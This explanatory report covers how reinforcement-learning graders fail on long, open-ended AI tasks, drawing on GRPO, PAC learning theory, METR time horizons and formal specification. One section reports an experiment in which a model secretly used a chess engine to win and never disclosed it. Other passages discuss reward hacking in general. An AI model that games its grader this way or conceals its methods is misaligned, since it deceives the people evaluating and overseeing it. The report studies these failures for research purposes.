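# Limits of Reward Signals for Verifying Open-Ended Outputs of Long AI Tasks

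## How models are trained on graded tasks

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge but does not make it good at completing tasks. To improve this, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward signal. The grader can be a program, a test suite, another language model or a person. The training software then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common.

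The tasks now include work that would take a skilled person hours or days, such as writing a research report, changing a large piece of software, or handling a customer's case under company rules. Such work has many acceptable results and usually no answer key. Graders check parts of the output or signs that it is correct, so a wrong output can still pass.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, people compare outputs and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces that second model with a programmatic check, such as comparing a final answer with a stored one or running a program against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, traces the newer method's name to the training recipe Tülu 3 and its popularity to the reasoning model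 DeepSeek-R1. The checks cost little and need no human labeling. Many researchers also assumed that a model could not easily game them, but much of the survey is evidence against this.

### The training loop

In rough outline, a round of training begins when the software gives the model a task and has it make several separate attempts. The attempts differ because the model chooses each piece of text partly at random. The grader scores every attempt. The software then compares each score with the group's average and changes the model's weights so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average attempts less likely. It repeats this over many tasks.

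A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The older PPO algorithm relies on a separate network to judge whether an attempt went better than expected. GRPO drops that network and compares the attempts with one another, as *COPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method, explains. The result of the comparison is the attempt's advantage:

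$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the score of attempt *i*, *A<sub>i</sub>* is its advantage, *μ* is the mean of the group's scores and *σ* is their standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The full update also limits how far one step can move the model, and often penalizes drift from a fixed earlier version.

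Suppose the model makes four attempts at a task, only the first is correct, and the grader scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The first attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and the other three get about −0.58 each. Training pushes the model strongly toward the first attempt and weakly away from each of the others.

Now suppose the grader gives fractional scores, and the four attempts earn 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58, because the formula measures only how each attempt compares with the others in its group. A poor output among slightly poorer ones therefore gets the same push as a perfect output among failures. This depends on dividing by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits that step, which would make the push toward the 0.4 attempt one-fifth as large as the push toward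 the perfect one. In both versions, the update uses only the differences between rewards, so it discards any information they carry about absolute quality.

If all four attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *RePO* (2025), a paper on reusing old attempts in training, notes that this typically happens when tasks are much too easy or much too hard. On long tasks, a model may fail every attempt in a group, and a pass-or-fail grader gives all those failures the same score. This is one reason developers want graders that give partial credit.

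The formula also assigns a single advantage to the whole attempt, and the update applies it to every piece of text in it. If the model takes a wrong turn at step 40, recovers, and passes at step 300, training reinforces the wrong turn along with the recovery. Likewise, if an error at step 300 causes the attempt to fail, training makes the 299 sound steps before it less likely. Over many attempts these effects should tend to average out, since good steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. But a single score provides less information about each step as the number of steps grows.

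### Graders and the two ways they err

Six kinds of grader cover most of what developers use:

- An answer match extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a stored reference answer.
- A test suite runs the software that the model wrote and checks its behavior on chosen inputs.
- A final-state comparison looks at what the attempt left behind, for example the orders and refunds in a shop's database, and compares it with the state that correct handling would have produced.
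- A rubric with a model grader is a list of weighted criteria that a language model applies to the output.
- A human grader reads or tries out the output and scores it.
- A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language.

None of the first five is an oracle, and the sixth settles only whether a proof establishes its formal statement. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a program that compares strings of characters, which may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different even though they are the same number. This is a false negative, a correct output that the grader rejects. A false positive is a wrong output that the grader accepts, such as a program that passes every test but fails on an untested input. For graders that give fractional scores, the two terms apply once someone has set a passing mark.

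Gupta and Joshi define the error rates as conditional probabilities:

- false positive rate = P(grader accepts | output is wrong)
- false negative rate = P(grader rejects | output is correct)

An output is wrong if it fails the standard the designer intended, and designers can choose different standards. A correct answer reached through bad reasoning counts as correct if the designer cares only about the final answer, but it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning and the grader checks only the answer.

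The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. It is easily confused with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which can be much higher. Suppose the model gets a hard task right in 10 attempts out of 100, and the grader accepts every correct output and one in ten wrong ones. It then accepts 10 correct outputs and 9 wrong ones, so nearly half of what it accepts is wrong, even though it errs on only 9 of the 100 attempts.

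Both errors directly affect training. In the earlier example of four attempts, only the first is correct. If the grader wrongly accepts the second as well, the scores become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then pushes the model toward the wrong output as strongly as toward the correct one. If the grader instead wrongly rejects the first attempt, all four scores are zero and the model learns nothing from its one success. If two attempts were correct and the grader rejected one of them, training would push the model away from a correct output.

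Gupta and Joshi conclude from an idealized analysis of GRPO that training amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. The analysis shows that GRPO raises the probability of success above that of the starting model. This result explains why training works, but it applies to any pass-or-fail reward, including one that accepts wrong answers. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a model learns to earn reward in a way that does not do what the task intended.

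### Open-ended tasks and long-horizon tasks

A task is open-ended if it has many acceptable outputs and nobody has a complete list of them. "Write a report on the causes of this factory's delays" is open-ended because two excellent reports might share hardly a sentence, whereas "What is 17 × 23?" has only one correct answer. A grader therefore cannot check an open-ended output against a list. It needs a general way to tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, and for most open-ended work no program can do that. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) describe this as a verification gap, which became visible once automatic rewards had succeeded in mathematics and coding. Rubrics are the main attempt to fill it.

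The gap arises when no precise statement covers everything that makes an output acceptable. Having many acceptable outputs is not enough to create it, since a theorem can have endless proofs and a proof checker can still pass or fail each one. Software falls in between, because tests check some of what a good change must do but miss things like whether colleagues can maintain the code.

A long-horizon task takes many dependent steps, often hours or days of skilled human work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives as its prototype of a long task debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An early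 mistake in such work can spoil everything after it, and a grader that checks only the end result may not reveal where the work went wrong.

A task can be open-ended but short, like writing a short poem, or long but not open-ended, like a computation with one right answer. Grading is hardest for tasks that are both long and open-ended, such as research projects.

### How long the tasks are now

METR summarizes a model's ability with a time horizon, which is the length of task it predicts the model will complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR has skilled professionals attempt many of the tasks in a set, runs the model on the same set, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The time horizon reflects the difficulty of the work rather than the model's running time, which is usually several times shorter.

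Models' time horizons have risen fast. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. By May the task set was too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements for METR with harder tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news outlet The Information, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now do jobs that would take a person about a work week, and their time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates rather than measurements, so the exact figure should be treated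 with some caution, but the trend is much too steep for this to change the broad picture.

However, the work-week figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. Results were weaker on the tasks in the same update that call for judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of them useful. METR's own ratings seem less negative. It rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. This result is directly relevant to grading because developers ask model graders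 to do the same kind of work.

METR had seen something similar in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some hard software tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, METR (2026) found that the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

One natural explanation is that models improve fastest on tasks with automatic graders, because reinforcement learning is easiest to apply there. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities improved at a faster rate on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. This fits the explanation but does not establish it. METR has few judgment tasks, and a staff member's opinion of whether a design is useful is a different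 measure from a time horizon, so nobody can yet say how large the gap is or whether it is closing.

Scoring may also explain part of the gap. In earlier work, METR found that AI agents' measured performance drops substantially when their work is scored holistically instead of by algorithm. This suggests that a careful person would reject some outputs that pass an automatic check. For its January update, METR revised the definitions of 40 of its own 170 tasks and removed 15 more, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to reward-hack, or the scoring program contained errors. METR also checks runs for reward hacking before it publishes a result, using language models, keyword searches and human reviewers.

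A training run uses the same kinds of checks, but it grades far more attempts than people could review by hand and updates the model in response to every score. The result is a model whose outputs earn high rewards. What can we conclude about an output from its high reward?

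## What counts as correct when many answers are acceptable

A high reward by itself shows only that the grader accepted the output. To measure how often the grader is wrong, we need a definition of "correct" that does not depend on the grader. This definition is trivial for arithmetic but takes some care for a factory report or a software change. When experts disagree about what is acceptable, every available definition involves a tradeoff.

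### The acceptable set

Learning theory usually treats correctness as membership in a set. Each task *x* has a set *h*<sup>∗</sup>(*x*) of all its correct outputs. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a theorem with many valid proofs, a specification that many programs meet, and a chess position with several winning moves. The model has to produce only one member of the set and does not need to identify the others.

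A model's error is the probability, over tasks, that its output falls outside the acceptable set:

$$\text{error}(g) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\left[\, g(x) \notin h^*(x) \,\right]$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the model's output for task *x*, and *P* is the distribution of tasks (how often each task comes up). An error of 0.05 means that one output in 20 is unacceptable when tasks arrive in those proportions. The figure does not show which output is unacceptable, and it stops applying if the mix of tasks changes.

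The outputs a grader accepts also form a set. Its false positives are the unacceptable outputs in that set, and its false negatives are the acceptable outputs missing from it.

The definition doesn't specify what counts as "the output". If the designer also cares how the model did the task, such as whether it followed a company's refund rules, the output has to include a record of the model's actions.

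### Probably approximately correct

A model learns about acceptable sets from a limited number of examples, which may by chance be unrepresentative. The standard framework for handling this, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, dates from 1984. It requires a learning method that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, produces a model whose error is at most *ε*. Here *ε* is the share of tasks the model may get wrong ("approximately"), and *δ* is the chance that the method produces a model worse than that ("probably"). With *ε* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.01, at least 99 training runs in 100 should give a model that gets at least 95% of tasks right.

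The framework assumes that the true standard belongs to a known class of candidates, each of which assigns a set of acceptable answers to every task. The learner does not know which candidate is true. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because if any set of answers could be acceptable on a new task, earlier tasks would carry no information about it. A class is PAC learnable if, for every *ε* and *δ*, some finite number of examples is enough, whichever candidate is true and whatever the distribution of tasks.

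These assumptions may not hold for long AI tasks. Nobody has specified a class of standards known to contain the true one for a good research report, and the tasks that developers train on may differ from those that users bring. The theory also puts no limit on computing time, so a positive result means that the examples contain enough information to learn from, but a practical training method may still fail to extract it.

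### Three kinds of feedback

Hanneke and colleagues compare what a learner can achieve when it sees different things during training:

| Feedback | What the learner sees for each training task | Nearest practical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | Every acceptable output | A question with a short, complete list of right answers |
| Yes or no | Whether an output it proposes is acceptable | Reinforcement learning with a perfect pass-or-fail grader |
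| Demonstration | One acceptable output that somebody else chose | Fine-tuning on examples of expert work |

Nobody can list the full set for an open-ended task, so that kind of feedback serves mainly as a best case. "Perfect" in the second row means that the grader never makes an error of either kind, and the results depend on this assumption.

One might expect a demonstration to be worth more than a yes or no, since it supplies a complete acceptable output instead of a single bit. But Hanneke and colleagues found that demonstrations can be much weaker. Their example has only three possible answers. To give it a setting, suppose that a shop can settle a complaint with a refund, a replacement or a repair, and that the learner knows one of these rules is in force:

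- Under a lenient rule, a refund is always acceptable, and so is exactly one of replacement and repair. Which one it is varies from case to case without any pattern.
- Under the strict rule, a refund is never acceptable, and replacement and repair always are.

One bit of yes-or-no feedback is enough for the learner to reach zero error. The learner proposes a refund in a single case. If the answer is yes, the rule is lenient, and the learner can give refunds from then on without making a mistake. If the answer is no, it can do the same with replacements.

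Suppose the learner instead studies the records of an employee who never gives refunds. Under a lenient rule, the employee picks replacement or repair, whichever is acceptable. Under the strict rule both are acceptable, so the employee could make the same choices. The records would then be identical, and the learner couldn't tell from any number of them which rule is in force. They also don't help with new cases, because the choices follow no pattern.

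We can calculate how badly the learner does. Let the strict rule hold with probability 1/3 and a lenient rule with probability 2/3, and let a fair coin decide between replacement and repair in each case. In a case that the learner has not seen:

- A refund is wrong if the rule is strict, which has probability 1/3.
- A replacement is wrong if the rule is lenient and the coin chose repair, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.
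- A repair is wrong with probability 1/3, by the same reasoning.

Every option is wrong a third of the time. If there are far more cases than demonstrations, nearly every new case is unseen, so the learner's average error stays close to 1/3 whatever it does. A learner that met the PAC requirement with *ε* = *δ* = 1/8 would have an average error of at most 1/4, so no learner can meet it, however many demonstrations it gets.

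Every demonstration in this example is correct, but the records contain nothing about the option the employee never chose. A grader can fill that gap because the learner can submit outputs that nobody demonstrated. This is a good reason to train with graders as well as demonstrations, provided the graders are accurate.

The example is a case of a general theorem. When a demonstration is acceptable under several candidate standards, the learner cannot tell from it which standard is correct, and so must find answers that satisfy all of them. Let *ℓ* be the largest number of acceptable answers that any task has. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to *ℓ* + 1 of its standards are learnable from full sets. In the shop, the intersection of the strict rule with a lenient rule is the patternless choice between replacement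 and repair, which nobody can learn.

The number *ℓ* + 1 comes from the size limit on the sets. If some sets, each with at most *ℓ* members, have no member in common, then every member of any given set is missing from at least one of the others. That set and at most *ℓ* others therefore already have no member in common, so groups of more than *ℓ* + 1 sets add no new conflicts.

### How many examples learning takes

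When a class is learnable and the number of possible answers is finite, Hanneke and colleagues also bound the number of examples needed. The bounds depend on a "dimension", a measure of how rich the class is. Ignoring the dimension and logarithmic factors, learning from full sets requires on the order of 1/*ε* examples, so halving the error takes about twice as many. The bound for yes-or-no feedback also grows as 1/*ε*, but it has an extra factor of *k*, the number of possible answers, because the learner in the proof proposes answers uniformly at random and tests any particular one only once in *k* tries on average. For whole documents *k* is enormous, though a pretrained model's proposals are much better than random ones.

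Learning from demonstrations can require on the order of 1/*ε<sup>ℓ</sup>* examples, where *ε* is the target error and *ℓ* is the maximum number of acceptable answers per task. With a target error of 1% and up to three acceptable answers, that is on the order of a million examples. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no method can improve this exponent for the worst classes, although some classes of the same dimension require only about 1/*ε* examples, or on the order of 100 in this case.

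The case *ℓ* = 2 shows where the exponent comes from. The tasks are the cells of an *n* × *n* grid, and each has two possible answers, 1 and 2. In each cell, a coin flip picks one acceptable answer, which the demonstrator shows. The other answer is also acceptable unless it is answer 1 in one hidden row or answer 2 in one hidden column.

The demonstrations carry no information about the hidden row and column. In a cell the learner has not seen, each answer has a 1/(2*n*) chance of being wrong. Getting the overall error well below 1/*n* therefore requires seeing most of the *n*² cells, which takes on the order of *n*² demonstrations. Learning is much easier if each example shows the full set of acceptable answers. After about 2*n* examples on average, the learner sees a cell where only answer 2 is acceptable, which reveals the hidden row. It can then answer 2 in that row and 1 everywhere else,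 and be wrong in at most one cell of the grid.

These results describe how the number of demonstrations required grows, but they are a poor guide to how many are needed in practice. For instance, at *ℓ* = 2 and an error of 0.1%, the proven minimum is only about 27 demonstrations per unit of dimension.

All these bounds assume a fixed cap on the number of acceptable answers, which is a more serious limitation for open-ended tasks. A length limit makes the number of acceptable research reports finite, but still so large that a bound of 1/*ε<sup>ℓ</sup>* is uninformative.

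The main tool in the theory of ordinary yes-or-no classification is the VC dimension, a number that is finite for learnable classes and infinite for all others. Finite parts of a class determine its value. Hanneke and colleagues prove that no number of this kind can separate learnable from unlearnable classes when the sets of acceptable answers are finite but have no uniform cap on their size. This is true whether the learner sees the full sets or only demonstrations.

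The proof uses an infinite sequence of blocks of tasks. Each task in block *j* has *j* + 2 possible answers, only one of which is unacceptable. A learner can handle the late blocks by guessing at random, since a guess is wrong with probability only 1/(*j* + 2). A class can therefore become more and more complicated in later blocks and still be learnable, but any dimension determined by finite parts of the class would be infinite because of that growing complexity.

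A large set of acceptable answers does not make a task unlearnable, and it can make the task easy. The theorem rules out a single number of the usual kind that determines which open-ended tasks are learnable. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a family of such numbers, one for each level of accuracy, could determine this when the acceptable sets are finite.

### Why copying demonstrations can fail

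Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, reach a more hopeful result about demonstrations by assuming that the list of candidate standards is finite. They also identify a weakness in fine-tuning, which usually maximizes likelihood, adjusting the model to make the demonstrated outputs as probable as possible. If the demonstrator's habits are simple enough to learn, the model copies them and is about as accurate as the demonstrator. But maximizing likelihood can fail when the demonstrator's choices among acceptable answers are too complex to learn, even if the standard itself is simple.

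Their smallest example has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate standards, one that accepts only 0 and one that accepts both. If the true standard accepts only 0, every demonstration shows 0, which fits both candidates. If the learner may pick any behavior that either candidate allows, maximum likelihood permits it to answer 1 on every new question, because no past demonstration counts against it. Its error can then be close to 100%, even though answering 0 would have been correct under both standards.

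Joshi and colleagues show that trying to fix this by allowing the learner fewer behaviors, such as only answering uniformly at random from one candidate's acceptable set, can fail just as badly. Suppose the true set has 101 answers, a rival set has 100, the two share exactly one, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. That answer has probability 1/100 under the rival set but only 1/101 under the true set. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the rival, and the resulting model is right one time in 100. These are worst cases for abstract learners, so they do not predict how often fine-tuning goes wrong in real language models.

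The method that Joshi and colleagues propose hedges across the candidate standards. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1. On each question the learner gives the answer that has the most total weight behind it, then sees a demonstration and updates the weights:

- If a candidate rejects the demonstrated answer, its weight drops to zero.
- If it accepts both the demonstrated answer and the learner's, its weight stays the same.
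- If it accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.

The learner chose the answer with the most support, so the candidates that double cannot outweigh those that drop to zero, and the total weight never rises. The true standard's weight doubles every time the learner makes a mistake, so after *M* mistakes it equals 2<sup>*M*</sup>. This cannot exceed the starting total, which is *N*, the number of candidates, so *M* is at most log<sub>2</sub> *N*. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes in total, even though nobody tells it when it has made one.

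The corresponding PAC guarantee requires on the order of (log *N*)/*ε* demonstrations, regardless of how many answers are acceptable. The shop example is consistent with this. With *n* cases there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible lenient rules, so log *N* grows in proportion to *n*, and the learner needs roughly as many demonstrations as there are cases.

The obstacle is computation, because a direct implementation has to keep a weight for every candidate. If the candidates are all the possible settings of a neural network that judges answers, their number grows exponentially with the size of the network. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version as an open problem.

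Demonstrators also make mistakes, in which case the model is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the demonstrator. The number of demonstrations required then rises to the order of 1/*ε*². *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable in general if the model returns one answer, but that the order of 1/*ε* is enough if it may return two or more and only the best one counts. Suppose one of two answers is right, and the demonstrator gives it only slightly more often than the other. The model would need many examples to work out which one the demonstrator favors, but it can return both without any. Someone must still recognize the better answer, so part of the difficulty moves from the model to the grader.

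### When qualified judges disagree

Every task so far has had a definite set of acceptable answers, but it is doubtful that much open-ended work does. One economist may accept a report that another rejects because of its method, and neither is necessarily mistaken.

An alternative is to call an output correct if a qualified judge would probably accept it. This picks out the same outputs as the acceptable set when qualified judges all agree and are right, but each definition leaves something out when they disagree.

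If a correct output is one that belongs to a set of acceptable outputs, the set has no sharp boundary when judges disagree. Suppose 60% of judges would accept an output. It is in the set if we require a majority and outside it if we require two-thirds, and nothing else about the output determines which rule to use. But this definition still allows for the judges to be wrong, since a proof with a subtle gap is outside the set even if every referee accepts it.

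One definition counts an output as correct if most qualified judges accept it. Under this definition, an output can be correct even if it contains an error that most judges miss, so training on their verdicts can reward outputs whose errors are hard to notice. The definition also doesn't distinguish between a 60% acceptance rate where the other 40% of judges have different tastes and one where they have spotted a real mistake. Somebody also has to decide who is qualified. The advantage of this definition is that we can measure correctness by showing outputs to a sample of judges and counting how many accept them.

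The agnostic setting, a version of Hanneke and colleagues' theory, fits this situation. The set of acceptable outputs is random, as if each task came with a randomly chosen judge, and the model's error is the probability that the judge rejects its output. Zero error may then be impossible, so the theory guarantees only that the model will do nearly as well as the best candidate standard, where a standard counts as wrong whenever its set differs at all from the judge's. This guarantee is very weak for open-ended work. Two experts would hardly ever accept exactly the same set of possible reports, so even the best standard would count as wrong almost every time, and the guarantee would allow the model an error close to 100%.

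Disagreement also makes demonstrations less informative. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in one case with three possible answers, a learner with only demonstrations can be stuck at an error at least 1/9 above the benchmark. For example, two-thirds of the judges might accept A and B, while the rest accept only C. The best choice is then A or B, which a third of the judges reject. If each judge demonstrates an answer they accept, and those who accept both A and B choose evenly between them, each answer appears a third of the time. The demonstrations would look the same if A or B were the odd one out instead. If these three possibilities are equally likely, any answer the learner picks has an average rejection rate of 4/9, which is 1/9 worse than the best choice. Asking random judges whether they accept each answer would soon show which one is the odd one out.

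Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, found a similar contrast for tasks that arrive one at a time. They count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best candidate standard. When the learner sees only demonstrations, this excess can grow in proportion to the number of tasks, even with only three candidates. If the learner also finds out whether its own answer was acceptable, the excess can grow roughly as the square root of the number of tasks, so the excess per task shrinks toward zero. They exclude the case where the learner finds out only whether its answer was acceptable and never sees a demonstration, because it might then fail repeatedly on the same task. That case is the closest to reinforcement learning on hard tasks, where every attempt in a group may fail.

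Chakraborty and Ma study another approach, robust evaluation, in which the model has to do about as well as the demonstrator under every plausible definition of a good answer. This avoids choosing a single definition. But where the definitions conflict, the demonstrator also does badly under some of them, so the requirement gets weaker as the definitions disagree more.

### A chess task with two readings

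The set of acceptable answers can also be unclear because the task description has more than one reasonable meaning. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a small experiment that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to replicate an earlier test. The prompt told the model that it was being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" against a top chess program. A win scored 1 and anything else scored 0. The model had access to Stockfish, a strong chess engine, in its working environment, and the prompt did not forbid using it. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed in its final output that it had done so.

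Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short file that defined them as what the model can work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, without mentioning engines or tools. In five new runs, Astra read the definition, never used the engine, and lost every game. To find a shorter wording, Hoang tried 41 prompt variations and gave the five most promising ones ten new runs each. Astra used the engine in one of ten runs when "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability", in none when the linked file contained only "Own reasoning.", and in three when it contained only "Your own knowledge."

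The original prompt fits at least two sets of acceptable outputs. A win with the engine is acceptable if "your ability" includes the tools within reach, but not if it means the model's own play. The grader scores only the result of the game, so it cannot distinguish these cases unless "the output" includes the model's actions. Under the stricter reading, the grader also conflicts with the stated purpose of measuring ability, because an honest loss is a good measurement but scores 0, while a win with the engine scores 1 without measuring the model's own play.

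Whether Astra's behavior was reward hacking depends on which set was intended. Hoang grants that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves, but argues that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one. On this view, the large effect of a small change in wording weakens the case that Astra knew it was cheating. That seems right, but a model that understood the intended meaning all along and took advantage of the loose wording would produce the same results.

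In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objected that a system that needs such exact phrasing is dangerous either way. Hoang could try dozens of wordings and keep those that worked, but a user needs to know in advance that the model will do what they meant. This objection is strong for long tasks, because their instructions leave out far more than those for a game of chess. The judge definition handles this case better, since most chess players would probably say that an engine's moves are no evidence of the model's own ability. But a judge who saw only the final score would miss the problem, as the grader did.

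The samples are small, and the results depend on the setup. Zero uses in five runs is clearly different from 20 in 20, but the true rate could still be as high as 45%. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* describes a separate pilot, with other prompts and settings, in which the model used an engine in only three of ten ordinary runs. It used one in none of ten runs when the prompt included a general agreement about honesty that did not mention engines. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about one time in ten. Newer models may also behave differently. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

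Hoang's definition file used ordinary English to narrow the set of acceptable answers, and the model still had to interpret it. For some tasks, people can instead write the standard in a formal language, so that a program can check whether an output meets it.

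## What formal verification guarantees

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that an output meets a precise specification. It is the strongest check a reward signal can use, because a sound proof checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. But the proof guarantees only the properties in the specification, and for open-ended tasks the hard part is writing a specification that matches what people want.

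### How a proof checker works

A proof checker takes a formal statement and a candidate proof. Suppose the statement is "for every whole number *n*, if *n* is even, then *n*² is even". Someone first writes it in a formal language such as Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Every term in it has an exact definition. For example, "*n* is even" means that *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. A person or a model then supplies a proof:

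1. Take any whole number *n* and assume that it is even.
2. By the definition, *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*.
3. Then *n*² = (2*k*)(2*k*) = 2(2*k*²).
4. Since 2*k*² is a whole number, *n*² meets the definition of even.

The checker confirms that each step follows from earlier steps, definitions or proved theorems by one of a fixed set of rules. If step 3 ended in 2(*k*²) instead, the checker would reject the proof.

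Real proofs contain far more detail, most of which Lean generates from short commands called tactics. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof in the same way regardless of who or what wrote it. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, points out in the talk *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it with an independent program.

Finding a proof can be extremely hard, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets its specification, but checking a finished proof is mechanical. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues that this makes language models and proof checkers a good match. The model can propose any number of flawed proofs, and because the checker rejects them, they waste only time and computing power.

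### What the guarantee covers

For software, the formal statement is usually that a program gives an acceptable output for every permitted input. In one example from de Moura, a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that decompressing the compressed data always returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level and all data smaller than 1 GiB. There are more than 10<sup>240</sup> possible inputs of 100 bytes, so tests can try only a tiny fraction of them. The proof covers them all because it is written for an arbitrary input, as the proof above is written for an arbitrary *n*.

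The guarantee also holds no matter how many attempts a model makes. Suppose an ordinary grader accepts each wrong output with probability 1%, independently of the others. A model that makes 500 wrong attempts then has a 99% chance of getting at least one accepted. A sound proof checker would never accept a proof of a false statement. This matters for training because reinforcement learning is in effect a search for whatever the grader accepts.

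Rejecting a proof establishes much less than accepting one, because the program may be correct even if the proof is flawed or incomplete. A grader that requires a proof can therefore produce many false negatives.

These guarantees assume that the checking software is sound. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one tactic report success although the kernel had not checked a complete theorem. The bug was in the software around the kernel, and at least three proofs claimed for the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. A badly designed training setup can have similar flaws. If it lets the model add axioms, for instance, the model can assume what it was supposed to prove.

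Developers can close such holes by fixing the bugs, restricting the permitted axioms and rechecking proofs with a stricter program. They know exactly what a valid proof is, so they can tell when the software has accepted an invalid one. Judging whether the statement being proved is the right one is much harder.

### Specifications that are too weak or too strong

*Verus-SpecGym*, by Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), treats the intended task as a set *R<sub>I</sub>* of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *y* is an acceptable output for input *x*. For any one input, these outputs are the acceptable set. The formal specification defines its own set of pairs, *R<sub>F</sub>*. A proof that program *p* meets the specification establishes that

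$$(x, p(x)) \in R_F \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ that the specification permits.}$$

People want the same statement with *R<sub>I</sub>* in place of *R<sub>F</sub>*. The two sets can differ in two ways:

- The specification is too weak if *R<sub>F</sub>* contains a pair that is not in *R<sub>I</sub>*. A wrong program can then pass, which is a false positive.
- The specification is too strong if *R<sub>I</sub>* contains a pair that is not in *R<sub>F</sub>*. A correct program can then fail, which is a false negative.

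A faithful specification has neither fault, so that *R<sub>F</sub>* = *R<sub>I</sub>*.

Sorting a list shows how easily this goes wrong. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, consider a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The obvious repairs can also fail. Suppose the input is [3, 1, 1], so the correct output is [1, 1, 3]:

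| Specification | Accepts [1, 1, 3]? | A wrong output it accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No item is smaller than the one before it | Yes | [ ] | Too weak |
| The same, and the output has the same values as the input, ignoring repeats | Yes | [1, 3] | Too weak |
| Each item is larger than the one before it, and every value appears as often as in the input | No | None | Too strong |
| Each item is larger than the one before it | No | [ ] | Both |
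| No item is smaller than the one before it, and every value appears as often as in the input | Yes | None | Faithful |

The zlib theorem is also an incomplete description of compression. Two programs that return their input unchanged would satisfy a theorem of the same form without compressing anything. In de Moura's example, the translated library also passed the original test suite, which covers some of what the theorem leaves out.

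A specification can also permit the wrong set of inputs. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. If the specification permits only lists without repeated values, a valid proof does not cover a list like [10, 20, 20, 30]. In the extreme case, the conditions on the input contradict each other, so no input meets them and every program satisfies the specification.

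### How often specifications miss the intent

Specifications written by experts are often wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems with human-written specifications in Lean. Three AI systems wrote their own specifications from the English descriptions and tried to prove them equivalent to the human ones. When a proof failed, the system had to explain why. The audit found 80 of the 161 human specifications arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

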